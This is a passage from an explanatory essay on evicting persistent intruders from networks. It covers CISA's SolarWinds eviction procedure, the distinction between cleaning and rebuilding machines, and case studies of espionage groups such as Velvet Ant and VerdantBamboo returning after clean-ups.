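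Secure Boot would have detected the altered start-up code, but Cisco locates Firestarter in the base operating system beneath the firewall software, where it survived the upgrade to the September releases. An ordinary restart did not remove it either, because it copied itself to a second location when the device began to shut down and arranged to start again from there. Unplugging the power cord turns the device off before Firestarter can do this.

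Cisco confirms that unplugging works but does not recommend it as the main remedy, since a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. It prefers reimaging, which means wiping the device and installing a fresh copy of its software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025) also recommends reimaging in its 2026 updates. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, nevertheless ordered providers to unplug the devices by 29 April, including those that showed no sign of compromise. This was a reasonable precaution because a compromised device could look clean. Cisco's check searches for a running process by name, and Cisco warns that the intruder could change the name. A week later it added that a legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck and produces a false alarm.

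### Access through a supplier

A firm can also let the intruder back in by reinstalling software from a tampered installer. Jomadkar, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the SoftwareOK attack chain*, investigated tampered installers for Q-Dir and DesktopOK, two small Windows programs. The installers also set up hidden programs that gave attackers lasting remote access to the computer. If a firm wiped such a computer and then ran the same installer from its shared drive, the attackers would regain access. To prevent this, the firm has to discard its saved copies and get an installer that the supplier has checked.

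Some suppliers have a standing connection to their customers, such as an account for remote maintenance or a key that lets one cloud service read data from another. An intruder at the supplier can use this connection to reach the customers, as in the cases that Kutscher describes. A customer can suspend the account, cancel the key and check how the supplier's account was used, but it depends on the supplier to remove the intruder and cannot inspect that work. If the customer issues a new key before the intruder is removed, the intruder may take that key as well.

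### Hard cases

An unpatched flaw is not a foothold under this definition. An intruder who returns through it has to break in again, anyone else who knows of it can do the same, and one patch stops them all. The surveyors would call this re-entry. A weakness that the intruder created is different. If the intruder switched off the password check on one of the surveyors' servers, the manufacturer's patches might never switch it back on, because nothing is wrong with the software. That changed setting is a foothold, and responders will find it only by comparing the server with its intended configuration.

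The intruder's knowledge of the network is harder to classify. After 122 days, the intruder knows what the surveyors' servers are called, which technician is careless and who approves payments, and this will make the next attack quicker. But knowing a server's name does not give access to it, so this knowledge fails the test. Responders also cannot remove it, so counting it as a foothold would make eradication impossible by definition. Some knowledge does work as a credential, however. The answers to the questions that a help desk asks before it resets a password are a foothold until the help desk changes the questions.

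A stolen password file can still give an intruder access after staff have changed their passwords, if any system accepts an old password or a new one that is easy to guess from it. One of the surveyors may have used the same password at the payroll company, or changed "Harbour7" to "Harbour8", which an intruder would try early on. Restoring the directory from an old backup could also bring back the old passwords and make a harmless file useful again. Responders should therefore test which passwords the systems accept instead of counting how many people have completed the reset.

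### Patching, cleaning and revoking

Patching corrects a flaw so that the same break-in no longer works. Cleaning removes what the intruder left on a device, by deleting it, reinstalling the software or replacing the hardware. Revoking makes systems stop accepting a credential or permission, including any the intruder created. Cisco advises all three for a compromised firewall: installing a fixed release, reimaging the device, and replacing its passwords, certificates and keys.

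The three tasks are separate because any one of them can succeed completely while another fails. The surveyors could carry out two perfectly and forget the third. Their patching includes changing the rule that lets staff log in from outside with only a password.

| What the surveyors do | What they forget | How the intruder returns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and revoke | Patching | Sends another false email and logs in with the password it collects |
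| Patch and revoke | Cleaning | Uses the program on the clerk's laptop, and captures the new passwords as staff type them |
| Patch and clean | Revoking | Uses the false backup account from any machine that can reach the directory |

The first of these is re-entry and the other two are re-emergence. Patching is the easiest of the three acts to check, because an inventory tool can collect the version number of each patched device. Those numbers would have shown the federal agency's firewall as fixed from the day the agency installed the update until the intruders used Firestarter again in March.

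## Eradication as a planned eviction

When responders declare an intruder eradicated, they claim that no foothold remains inside some boundary, and the claim means little unless someone specifies that boundary. The surveyors could rebuild their file server and truthfully say that no foothold remained on it while the intruder still controlled the directory.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (May 2021) gives a full procedure for drawing such a boundary and clearing what lies inside it. An intruder had added malicious code to several versions of SolarWinds Orion, the monitoring software that the retailer's attackers also used in 2026. The intruder entered US government agencies and companies through Orion and by other routes, then compromised sign-on systems to reach the victims' Microsoft cloud services. The US government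 attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

As a containment measure, CISA's *ED 21-01*, an emergency directive of 13 December 2020, required civilian agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately. Eviction came later, and only for "Category 3" networks, where the intruder had done more than receive a first signal from the malicious code. In April 2021 CISA ordered agencies with such networks to complete the preparatory phase by 16 July, and the other two phases as well if the first revealed further hostile activity. Agencies had to justify any deviation from the instructions.

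### A boundary of trust and passwords

CISA defines the network to clear as any network with machines that "share either a logical trust or any account credentials" with an affected copy of Orion, regardless of how the machines are cabled, where they are or who owns them. A logical trust exists when one system accepts logins that another system has checked.

The surveyors can draw the same kind of boundary around their file server, even though they don't run Orion. A branch office two hundred miles away is inside if its staff log in through the same directory, and the cloud mail service is inside because it accepts the firm's single login. The computer that runs a plotter on the next desk is outside if it has its own password, but inside if the technician gave it the same password as everything else.

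To find out how far an intrusion may have spread within the boundary, CISA suggests tracing credentials from machine to machine. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with the machines known to be compromised.
2. List every credential stored or used on them.
3. Add every system that those credentials accessed.
4. Repeat with the added systems until a round adds nothing new.

At the surveyors' firm, the first round identifies the technician's password and the machines it opened. If a directory administrator once logged in to one of those machines, the second round adds the directory server. That server holds everyone's password, so the third round adds the whole firm. With a single directory, the loop will often end this way. The loop also depends on logs, and the surveyors' records start in April. For March, they would have to include every system a password could have opened, which is a longer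 list than the systems it did open.

CISA says an agency should assume that the intruder holds the most powerful administrator credentials on the Orion server unless it can confirm that all its credential activity is harmless.

Even complete eradication leaves some risk. CISA warned that the corrected version of Orion was still risky because the intruder had long had access to the system SolarWinds used to build it and was probably well placed to find other flaws in the code. If the intruder returned through one of those flaws, that would be a new intrusion and would not by itself show that the eradication had been incomplete.

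### Preparing the network

Throughout preparation, responders communicate through channels outside the compromised systems. They trace the credentials, look for the intruder's known methods and check whether anyone has forged sign-on statements. CISA says that if the intruder has forged these statements or holds administrator credentials, fixing individual servers and accounts will probably not remove the intruder. In that case, the affected agency should treat everything within the shared identity system as compromised and rebuild the services that establish who its users are.

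Responders also check the settings of routers, firewalls and similar devices, both those in use and those that would load at the next restart, since an intruder might have changed only one set. They rewrite firewall rules to block every connection that nobody can justify, and remove internet access from domain controllers. They work out exactly how the local directory connects to the cloud, because they will have to cut that connection and restore it afterwards.

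Having as many computers as possible switched on during the eviction is troublesome but necessary, because any that are off will miss the changes. A laptop left in a car boot that week, for example, comes back with its old settings and whatever the intruder left on it. CISA suggests confining computers that reconnect later to a small separate network until someone has checked that they have every update.

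### Eleven steps in a fixed order

The eviction itself takes the organisation off the internet for three to five days. CISA lists eleven steps:

1. Cut the network off from the internet.
2. Reset the password of krbtgt, the account behind the directory's login tickets, twice.
3. Remove the malicious programs found during preparation.
4. Check the software on network devices against the manufacturer's records, reload it if possible and restart the devices.
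5. Cancel any second-step login devices that look suspicious or that nobody can account for.
6. Rebuild compromised machines.
7. Regain control of the directory and the sign-on server, using new administrator arrangements.
8. Replace the passwords and keys, from ordinary staff accounts to the secrets that network devices share.
9. Separate the cloud services from the local network and clean them up.
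10. Clear stored internet addresses on all machines and restart every server and workstation.
11. Verify that all the steps are complete.

CISA insists on this order but explains only parts of it. For example, responders can do step 3 while they wait for the krbtgt resets to spread, but they should not restart network devices until the resets have finished, because a restart could interrupt the process. Most of the other reasons are fairly easy to infer.

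Defenders cut the intruder's connection first because this protects every later step. Hidden programs may keep running, but the intruder can no longer send them new commands or collect the data they gather.

The password reset comes as late as step 8 because a domain controller stores a scrambled version of every password in one database file, which an intruder in control of that server can copy. If the surveyors had all six hundred staff choose new passwords on the first morning, with the intruder still connected and in control of the server, the intruder could copy the file again. The firm would have used up its most disruptive measure and gained perhaps a day.

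In a February 2024 advisory, CISA and its partner agencies describe Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, copying this database several times from the same victim over long periods. The agencies do not say whether those victims had changed their passwords between copies, but an intruder who copies the database repeatedly would pick up any change.

But the same advisory makes the order look less settled. Its list of immediate measures puts password resets second, straight after cutting the connection, whereas the original text of CISA's emergency directive told agencies to reset credentials "after (and only after)" removing the intruder's accounts and known means of persistence. The difference may be that Volt Typhoon relies heavily on stolen accounts and on tools already in the operating system, so there may be little malicious software to remove first. Early resets are also much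 safer once the network is offline. For victims that cannot disconnect, CISA and its partners recommend shutting down all non-essential internet traffic instead. The older order seems wiser in that case, because an intruder who still has a channel may be able to steal the new passwords.

Resetting krbtgt this early is harder to justify, because at step 2 the responders have not yet rebuilt the domain controllers. Starting early does give the resets time to spread through a large network. But if responders later find malware on a domain controller, they should reset krbtgt twice more.

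In the cloud, too, responders secure administrator accounts first. They revoke all existing login tokens only after that, because an intruder who still controlled an administrator account could just log in again. They also make sure that no account from the local directory has administrator rights in the cloud, since an intruder who regained control of the directory could use such an account to take over the cloud as well.

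Each computer has its own password, which it uses to identify itself to the directory and changes every 30 days by default. CISA recommends shortening this interval to two or three days during the eviction, which may partly explain why the network has to stay offline for so long.

### Reconnection and the sixty days after it

At step 11, the responders check whether they have done every task on every relevant system, whether unfinished machines are off the network and whether rebuilt machines have their patches. These checks cover the responders' own work, so a team could pass all of them and still miss a kind of foothold that nobody had thought to list.

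CISA calls every step necessary for a full eviction but never says that the steps together are sufficient. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Eric Goldstein (2021), then the agency's head of cybersecurity, said more cautiously that the aim was to "reduce the likelihood that a threat actor retains a foothold". Senior leaders receive an estimate of the remaining risk, and the decision to reconnect depends on their confidence in the work.

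Agencies spend the next 60 days rebuilding the way administrators work. Administrators get separate computers used only for administration, and their most powerful rights expire after a set time. These changes are disruptive, so CISA wants agencies to plan in advance for things to break. Close monitoring starts at the same time but has no end date, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience".

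In January 2026, CISA closed the directive along with nine others and judged that it had achieved its objectives, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over*.

### The cost of eviction and the case for doing less

Two months before the procedure came out, CISA published a one-page paper to prepare leaders for an eviction. *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) calls full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex" and warns that the network will be offline for several days, but it does not estimate the cost. It advises leaders to assess how badly the intruder has compromised the network and the long-term risk of letting the intruder stay, then provide the staff and tools or hire a company with experience of such intruders. If they do not evict the intruder, CISA says, they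 risk long-term undetected access, further theft of sensitive data and a loss of public trust.

Those reasons are strong for a government ministry, but a private firm might weigh them differently. Suppose the surveyors would lose half of their six hundred employees' work during four days offline. At $400 per person per day, that is $480,000, and contractors would cost another $170,000. Removing only the footholds they know about would cost $50,000, so full eviction would cost $600,000 more. If the intruder's return would cost the firm $2 million, full eviction is worth the extra money only if it lowers the chance of a return by at least 30 percentage points. These figures are invented, but a firm whose secrets are old tender documents could reasonably choose either option.

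Other organisations cannot stop operating. In its 2013 guide to malicious software, NIST accepts that an organisation may leave an infected machine connected if the machine does critical work and disconnecting it would do more damage than the infection. A hospital may have several such machines.

CISA also lets an agency take only the compromised machines and accounts offline if it can "authoritatively and comprehensively" identify them. Identifying them all is most of the agency's problem, and it is hard because, as CISA points out, an intruder with many stolen accounts looks like ordinary staff doing ordinary work.

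Partial measures can also make a later eviction harder because they may alert the intruder, as Aldridge argued. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), gives the same warning about intruders who break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to watch for signs of detection. The advisory says only that a simultaneous removal "may be necessary", and it reminds victims that breach-reporting laws still apply. A firm with a legal duty to notify its customers may not be able to keep its discovery of the intruder secret for as long as its investigators would like.

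The agencies add that when one organisation responds, the intruders may hide themselves better in other organisations' networks. The surveyors have little incentive to care about this, and it applies to a full eviction as well as a partial one.

Partial removal is defensible when an outage would do more harm than the intruder, or when the intruder's return would do little harm. The organisation should then describe the result as containment and keep its restrictions in place. It should not tell its board that the intruder is gone when it has removed only what it has found.

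### Cleaning machines or rebuilding them

At step 6, the responders have to decide which machines to wipe. CISA's rule is to rebuild any machine the intruder altered, but a rebuild may be unnecessary if the intruder read data on a machine and there is no sign of alteration.

The main reasons to clean a machine in place rather than rebuild it are practical. Cleaning is quicker, the user keeps their programs and settings, and the responders don't need a trustworthy copy of everything the machine runs. If the malicious program is common and analysts have fully described it, a tool that removes its known parts may be enough.

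Rebuilding a system avoids the need to identify everything the intruder installed, which is why Barracuda replaced its gateways. Cleaning depends on a list of what to remove, and that list may come from the infected machine. NIST warns that malicious software may have disabled or altered the computer's security tools so that they report nothing wrong, and advises examining the disk with a separate, trusted set of tools. The "no sign of being altered" condition in CISA's rule is therefore only as reliable as the tools used to check it.

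Small error rates also add up. Suppose the intruder altered 40 machines and cleaning leaves something behind on 2 in every 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are clean is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If rebuilding fails on only 1 machine in 1,000, the chance is about 96 per cent.

The first calculation assumes that the outcomes on the 40 machines are independent. If all 40 carry identical copies of one program, a method that works on the first will probably work on the rest, and the chance of complete success by cleaning is nearer to 98 per cent. This is roughly the case with mass-produced malicious software. The first calculation is a better fit for a persistent intruder who has installed several unrelated programs, as Aldridge reported such attackers commonly do. For the SolarWinds intruder, CISA says that in many cases the safest course is to rebuild the whole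 environment.

Rebuilding carries its own risks. It destroys evidence, so CISA told capable agencies to copy the memory or disks of their Orion servers before disconnecting them, and barred Category 3 agencies from rebuilding those servers without consulting it first. Rebuilding also requires a clean source, so agencies had to label and isolate their backups of the affected Orion versions to avoid accidentally reinstalling the malicious code. Because a machine rebuilt from an old copy may lack recent patches, step 11 includes a check for them.

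Few rebuilds start from nothing. CISA required agencies with permission to rebuild to install a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media, but let them restore the old settings if they followed SolarWinds's instructions. That was sensible, since entering years of settings by hand would be slow and error-prone. But anything carried over needs checking. If the surveyors built a new directory server and imported the old list of accounts, they would import the false backup account too.

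Rebuilding is the better default for any machine that a persistent intruder controlled, and especially for the directory. Cleaning is reasonable if the infection is well understood, the machine holds no powerful credentials, and someone examines its disk from outside.

### Plans built from observed behaviour

The 2021 procedure addresses one campaign, although CISA and its partners said in 2024 that its steps apply to any organisation with a compromised Windows directory. It also lists what to do without explaining how. On 30 July 2025 CISA released a more general tool. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) says it fills a "critical gap" in defenders' understanding of the actions they need to take. Jermaine Roebuck, who led threat hunting at the agency, said in CISA's press release that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and their order.

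The free tool combines COUN7ER, a database of more than 100 countermeasures for use after a break-in, with Playbook-NG, a web application that selects from it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed both under contract. The tool's index is ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques that MITRE also maintains.

A responder enters the incident's ATT&CK techniques into Playbook-NG, or describes the intruder's activity in ordinary words. The tool matches these to countermeasures, and the responder exports the resulting plan in a format such as Word or Excel. SecurityWeek's *Open Source CISA Tool Helps Defenders With Hacker Containment, Eviction* explains that each database entry covers the intended outcome, preparation, risks and related countermeasures. The application doesn't store what users type, which matters to victims who don't want a list of their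 weaknesses kept elsewhere.

Several entries in CISA's database turn steps from the 2021 procedure into separate tasks, such as cancelling a suspicious second-step login device, replacing the sign-on server's certificates and revoking Microsoft 365 login tokens. A small firm without specialists could use the database to get a decent first draft of an eviction plan in a few minutes.

The draft can only be as complete as the observations behind it. CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips*, the tool's front page, invites users to start from techniques they have observed in their own environment or know about from threat intelligence. Intelligence helps because a group that used a technique on another victim may have used it here without being detected. The tool's templates, which list the techniques typical of an attack such as ransomware, also help. Neither helps much when nobody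 has identified the intruder or when the intruder has changed methods.

The 2021 procedure deals with undetected footholds more bluntly. Responders replace every directory password, whether or not they have evidence that the intruder stole it, and restart every server and workstation. These measures cover a whole class of footholds, including those that nobody has found. This breadth also makes them more work, and they still miss any class that the planners left out. A team using the newer tool can add such measures to its playbook, but it has to decide to do so, because the evidence alone may not show that they are needed.

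If the surveyors enter only what they know on 3 July, they may get sound advice about stolen accounts and remote logins, but nothing they have entered points to the program on the clerk's laptop.

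## Cases in which the intruder came back

Suppose the surveyors carry out their eviction in August, and in October an administrator account copies a folder of tenders at two in the morning. The intruder is probably back, but that doesn't explain what went wrong.

The responders should first ask whether the access used in the October theft already existed when they declared the eviction complete. If it did, the eviction failed and the intruder has re-emerged. If the intruder had to break in again, the case is a re-entry if they used the same weakness as in March, and a fresh intrusion if they used a new one. A fresh intrusion can follow even a perfect eviction.

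Real cases are harder to classify. The comparison requires responders to know how the intruder first got in, and an organisation that no longer has the logs from that time may never find out. A return can also depend on two things, such as a stolen password and a login page that should never have been exposed to the internet. This is best called re-emergence, because the intruder could not have used the page without a password that the clean-up had left valid. The thief in October may also be a different person, since intruders sell access to each other.

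### Footholds on machines that nobody watched

In late 2023 the incident-response company Sygnia began work for a large organisation that had an espionage group in its network. Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group 'Velvet Ant' Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence* (2024) reports that the group, which the company links to China, had been there for about three years. The first clean-up was close to what Aldridge recommends. The responders identified the intruders' tools, worked out the scope of the intrusion and drew up a plan before they removed anything. They also set alerts to catch any attempt to return.

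There were still no alerts. But the organisation still had servers running Windows Server 2003, which kept few logs and did not have the organisation's detection software. On some of them the intruders had left PlugX, a remote-control program that several Chinese groups have used since 2008. It had been dormant for months, so the responders had very little to detect, and the intruders now used it to resume work. Dark Reading's *China's 'Velvet Ant' APT Nests Inside Multiyear Espionage Effort* dates the return to a few days after the clean-up. Sygnia gives no interval and does not explain how it noticed the return.

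The intruders moved from the old servers to newer computers, tampering with the detection software each time before they installed PlugX. When they failed to disable it on one workstation, they didn't install PlugX there. This caution matters for anyone planning a clean-up. The remaining footholds survived because they were in places the responders' tools didn't cover, so repeating the same search more carefully would probably have missed them again.

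The second clean-up was much bigger. Responders wiped and reinstalled dozens of machines, retired many of the old servers and blocked hundreds of known traces of the intruders, such as addresses and files. Several days later, new monitoring detected PlugX appearing on more machines. These copies had no outside address to contact, which puzzled the investigators until they found that the copies were receiving commands from one of the organisation's own file servers.

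The investigators left the file server running and watched it. They saw another internal address connecting to the port PlugX was using and traced it to a load balancer, a device that spreads incoming traffic across several servers. Nobody had included the load balancer in either clean-up because it was not supposed to be running. A team had begun installing it years earlier for a disaster-recovery project and never finished.

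The organisation had two of these load balancers, both running outdated software and directly exposed to the internet, and the intruders had compromised both. A program on the one the intruders were using contacted their server once an hour for instructions. The responders had already blocked that server's address at the main firewall, but the load balancers were not behind it, so the block did not affect them.

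The first return was clearly re-emergence, because the dormant PlugX was there before the clean-up. The second almost certainly was too, because Sygnia treats the load balancers as one of several footholds the group had kept for a long time. A company spokesperson told Dark Reading that the group had "strongholds" in different parts of the network, some dormant and kept only as a fallback. Sygnia could not establish how the intruders got into the load balancers, so they could conceivably have broken in through an old flaw in the few days after the second clean-up.

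The responders scoped the intrusion first and acted on a plan, but the plan failed twice, which counts against the view that enough preparation will make an eviction work. CISA's eviction procedure includes checking the software on network devices, but this would have caught the load balancers only if someone had put them on the list. A physical inventory of the server room might have helped more than further analysis of PlugX. Retiring old servers was also sound, because it removes whatever is on them without anyone having to find it first.

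Sygnia says it "eventually ousted" the group but does not describe the final removal, so the case shows much more about why earlier attempts failed than about what finally worked. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports newer research that links Velvet Ant to intrusions lasting up to ten years, including some in networks with no direct internet connection. Responders who find this group again have good reason to look back further than three years.

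### A password that still worked

In September 2025 the security company Volexity investigated odd traffic from a storage appliance at an unnamed organisation. The appliance was supposed to copy files to a cloud service run by its maker, Egnyte. According to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*, the appliance was contacting a domain the attackers controlled.

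Volexity attributed the intrusion to VerdantBamboo, its name for a Chinese espionage group, and published its findings in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group had first broken in at least 18 months before the discovery. It had installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on the appliance and used it, along with stolen passwords, to reach the organisation's Microsoft 365 accounts. This made the logins seem to come from inside the organisation's network.

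The organisation cleaned up and believed it had evicted VerdantBamboo completely, but the group was back within days, according to Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*. The organisation had left its firewall's administration page exposed to the internet, without a second login step. The intruders logged in with a stolen administrator password, set up remote access and used it to reach other machines. They then put two more programs on a network storage device. One gave them control of the device, and the other was probably a spare.

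CyberSensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* reports that this second entry prompted an investigation at the organisation's managed services provider, a contractor that runs IT systems for its customers. Volexity found BRICKSTORM on the provider's firewall too, where it had also been for at least 18 months. Volexity believes the group originally reached the organisation through the provider.

VerdantBamboo's return was a re-emergence, because the group used a stolen password that a system still accepted, and such a password is a foothold. Bagwe, in *Chinese State-Sponsored VerdantBamboo Actors Spent 18 Months Inside Corporate Network*, writes that the group "came back through a different door", which makes it sound like a new intrusion. A second login step would probably also have stopped the group, but even without that step, a stranger who lacked the password would have had to break in.

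It is less clear where the missed foothold was. Perhaps the intruders had stolen the password before the clean-up and the organisation forgot to revoke it. But if the organisation did change the password and then gave the new one to its provider, the intruders could have stolen it again there. Changing it once more would fix only the first problem. Daily Security Review concludes that evictions of this group are unlikely to last unless they deal with the provider's credentials and the administration of network appliances at the same time. CISA's 2021 rule, which draws the boundary around shared trust and credentials, could have brought the provider's systems into the first clean-up.

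The intruders had used a flaw in the Egnyte appliance to gain extra rights on it. Egnyte did not fix the flaw until March 2026, about six months after the discovery, but patching would not have helped much because the intruders did not need the flaw to come back.

The press accounts differ on when the intruders installed the two new programs. The Hacker News says that they installed both after they returned, and VPN Central says the same of the main one, but Daily Security Review suggests at one point that both were already running during the clean-up. If so, the organisation missed the programs as well as a password, but the case would still be re-emergence. None of the three explains how anyone noticed the return. Daily Security Review says of the ending only that the intrusion was eventually "fully contained".

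### Returning by a new route

In late 2019, Volexity dealt with an even more stubborn group. Its president, Steven Adair, was investigating an ordinary breach at an American think tank when his team noticed a second, much more skilled group in the same network. Zetter (2023), a journalist's account of the SolarWinds investigation, reports that these intruders came back several times a week to copy the email of particular executives, policy experts and IT staff.

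Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) reports that investigators found several hidden programs and other tools that had kept the Dark Halo group undetected on a think tank's network for several years. They removed the group, but it returned by exploiting a flaw in the administration page of the think tank's mail server. *Volexity news* (2021), a summary of the company's statements, dates this second incident to early 2020.

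Towards the end of the incident, Volexity's investigators saw the group open a mailbox that should have required a second login step. The mail server's logs showed a correct password but no request for the second step, and the logs of Duo, which provided that step, showed no login attempt at all. The group had taken a secret key from the mail server and used it to make a browser cookie that the server accepted as proof of the second step. Volexity stresses that this was not a flaw in Duo's product. It advises victims to replace all such keys after a breach and to reject new passwords that resemble the old ones.

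The investigators removed the group again. In July 2020 they noticed suspicious administrator commands on the mail server and irregularities in how phones were synchronising mail. The group had returned and was exporting the mail of selected staff. In at least one export it requested only messages received since 1 March. This would be consistent with the group collecting mail it had missed since its last visit, although Volexity does not say so.

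The evidence pointed to the server that ran SolarWinds Orion, but Volexity's investigators could not tell how the group had got into it. The machines had restarted several times before the investigators arrived, and each restart had erased the working memory. Since Volexity could not explain the breach, it did not feel able to report it to SolarWinds. On 13 December another security company, FireEye, revealed that attackers had hidden a program in an Orion update. Volexity compared the internet addresses and other traces and recognised the attack it had investigated.

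The third entry was a fresh intrusion, because neither of the first two clean-ups could have closed a hole in a supplier's update. The second was probably fresh as well, since Adair says in BloombergQuint's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* that his team kept finding the group "returning because of a new vulnerability". The stolen Duo key makes this less certain, because Volexity does not say when the group took it. If the group took it in 2019, at least one foothold survived the first clean-up.

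On the whole, the two clean-ups seem to have worked, because a group that still had a convenient way in would have had little reason to exploit a new flaw in the mail server. The group's entry through Orion is weaker evidence, since the group used Orion against many targets at once and might have used it here even if it still had another way in.

Nobody could have classified the third entry correctly in July 2020. The investigators had already removed the group twice, and they could not explain how the server had been compromised. They had not missed a foothold, though that would have been the natural guess. They learned the cause five months later because another victim of the same campaign found it. Other returns that look like missed footholds may also have causes that nobody has discovered yet.

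*Tales from the Trenches*, by the security company SecureWorks and now on Sophos's website, describes intruders who were logging in to an organisation's VPN, which its staff used to connect from outside. Responders closed the routes the intruders had used and changed the credentials, and the organisation required a second login step for all remote access.

Two months later the company's detection software found PlugX on a computer running Windows XP. A member of the recruitment team had probably opened a fake CV sent by email. The malicious code ran behind a genuine, digitally signed antivirus program, which investigators might easily have ignored. The malware tried to contact its controller but got no reply, and the network records showed that nobody had used it yet.

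The investigators then searched the whole organisation for the same behaviour, looking at how the program restarted itself, which programs had launched which, and where they connected. They found two more compromised machines and cleaned all three. SecureWorks considers that eviction complete.

SecureWorks calls the case a "re-entry", by which it means any attempt to return. In the narrower sense it was probably a new intrusion, because the first route was a remote login and the second an email attachment. But SecureWorks doesn't say how the intruders got the VPN passwords. If they tricked staff by email, the false CV exploited much the same weakness, and the case would be re-entry in the narrower sense too. SecureWorks also only "suspected" that the same people were responsible. It may have been someone else, since many groups use PlugX and recruiters routinely open files from strangers.

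The responders caught this return early because they were watching for behaviour. SecureWorks says that a search for the addresses and files from the first intrusion would have missed it, which is plausible because the intruders had changed both. It also says that if an organisation sees no attempts to return, this "likely means they were missed". That claim is too strong, because by the same reasoning no client could ever conclude that it was rid of an intruder. SecureWorks also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells detection software.

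A fifth case cannot be classified because Sygnia's *Eradicating A Persistent Attacker* does not say how the attacker came back. The attacker, a ransomware specialist, gained administrator rights over a client's whole network, including its backups. The client removed the attacker, noticed a return and removed the attacker again before hiring outside help. Sygnia found that the attack had started three hours after the first entry. It searched for known traces to confirm that no dormant programs remained, but the Velvet Ant case makes it hard to accept such a search as sufficient on its own.

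### How often intruders return

These cases don't show how common returns are. One figure in Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* looks like a return rate. In 2025 "prior compromise" was the third most common way into a victim's network, at 10 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, up from 8 per cent the year before. For ransomware operations, the same measure was 30 per cent.

However, Kutscher defines prior compromise as entry through a foothold that a separate group established. Kutscher's figure therefore measures how often one group passes access to another, and would not include the returns of Velvet Ant and VerdantBamboo. It shows that an old foothold is dangerous even if the intruder who made it has lost interest. If the surveyors miss the program on the clerk's laptop, a ransomware group might use it even though the spies may never do so again.

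The line between one group and another is also uncertain. In the first half of 2025, callers tricked employees into giving access to their companies' cloud data, and the victims later received demands for money. Because the demands came so long after the thefts, Kutscher counts the thieves and the extortionists as two groups, although they may be the same people. An intruder who came back after a long absence could likewise be counted as a separate group and included in the prior-compromise figure.

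The figures come from targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025, and the percentages cover only the investigations that established how the intruder got in. That probably excludes many of the longest intrusions, where the logs no longer go back far enough. Kutscher gives the size of the sample as more than 500,000 hours of work, not as a number of victims. Ransomware made up 13 per cent of the investigations, but without the total, readers cannot tell how many incidents the rise from 15 to 30 per cent is based on, or how much of it is chance.

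The 30 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often extortion victims are attacked again, because it only describes how attacks began. Measuring that would require following the same organisations over time and deciding what counts as a second attack. A gang that still has a victim's files can demand more money a year later without re-entering the network. The victim would reasonably say it had been attacked again, but no eviction could have prevented the second demand.

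### What response firms can and cannot show

Most public information about failed evictions comes from companies that sell incident response, and their business affects which cases they publish. Successful evictions are largely missing because they make dull articles, and so are returns that nobody noticed.

Published cases can greatly undercount how often intruders come back. In a hypothetical example, a company evicts intruders from 100 clients and 30 of the intruders come back, but the company notices only 15 of the returns and publishes three.

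| What is counted | Returns per 100 evictions |
|---|---|
| Returns that happened | 30 |
| Returns that the company noticed | 15 |
| Returns that the company published | 3 |

A company that missed half of all intruder returns would, in good faith, report a return rate of 15 per cent when the true rate was 30 per cent. It could correct the figure only if it knew what share of returns it missed. Readers who see three reported failures know even less, because they can't tell whether these came from ten evictions or a thousand.

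Defenders may well miss a large share of returns. Kutscher reports that in 34 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, an outsider such as the police or a security company told the victim about the intrusion. In another 14 per cent, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. Organisations watch more closely after a breach, which should help, but returning spies won't announce themselves and have learned how the defenders found them last time.

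The published cases are also an odd selection. At least three of the five involve espionage, but in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), espionage groups made up only 16 per cent of the groups observed in 2025, while financially motivated ones made up 41 per cent. SANS warns that such reports each reflect the clients of the company that wrote them, and that the trends may not match the experience of any particular organisation or industry.

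Commercial interests can also shape a company's account. Describing the intruder as exceptionally skilled makes the first failure look excusable and the second contract look necessary. The victims are usually anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what the company says. But Sygnia and Volexity both described intruders returning after clean-ups they had worked on themselves, even though this could reflect badly on them. Their accounts of what they missed are probably more reliable than their claims about how the cases ended.

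Such reports are good evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. The Velvet Ant case alone shows that experienced responders can scope an intrusion, follow a plan and still leave a working foothold behind. But five cases, or even fifty chosen in the same way, could not show that most evictions fail. To show that, someone would have to follow every client after an eviction, including those with nothing to report, and search their networks again at fixed intervals. The intervals would have to be long, because the PlugX on the old servers had been dormant for months before anyone used it.

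## How a defender can judge that the intruder is gone

The surveyors' directors have to decide in August whether to reconnect the firm and stop paying the contractors, so they can't wait a year or two for another search of the network to show how well the eviction worked. No single observation can prove that the intruder is gone, since even one hidden program would mean the eradication was incomplete. A clean result is evidence of eradication only if responders would probably have seen a different result had a foothold remained.

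### Searches and outside records

Repeating a search helps most when the second search uses a different method. Mandiant found that an intruder on a Dell system that protects virtual machines had replaced BRICKSTORM with a new program, GRIMBOLT, in September 2025. Mandiant could not tell whether the intruder had planned the change or was reacting to the investigators. A responder looking only for BRICKSTORM's files could have found none and called the machine clean. Monitoring network traffic could still have detected GRIMBOLT, because it used the same command channel as BRICKSTORM.

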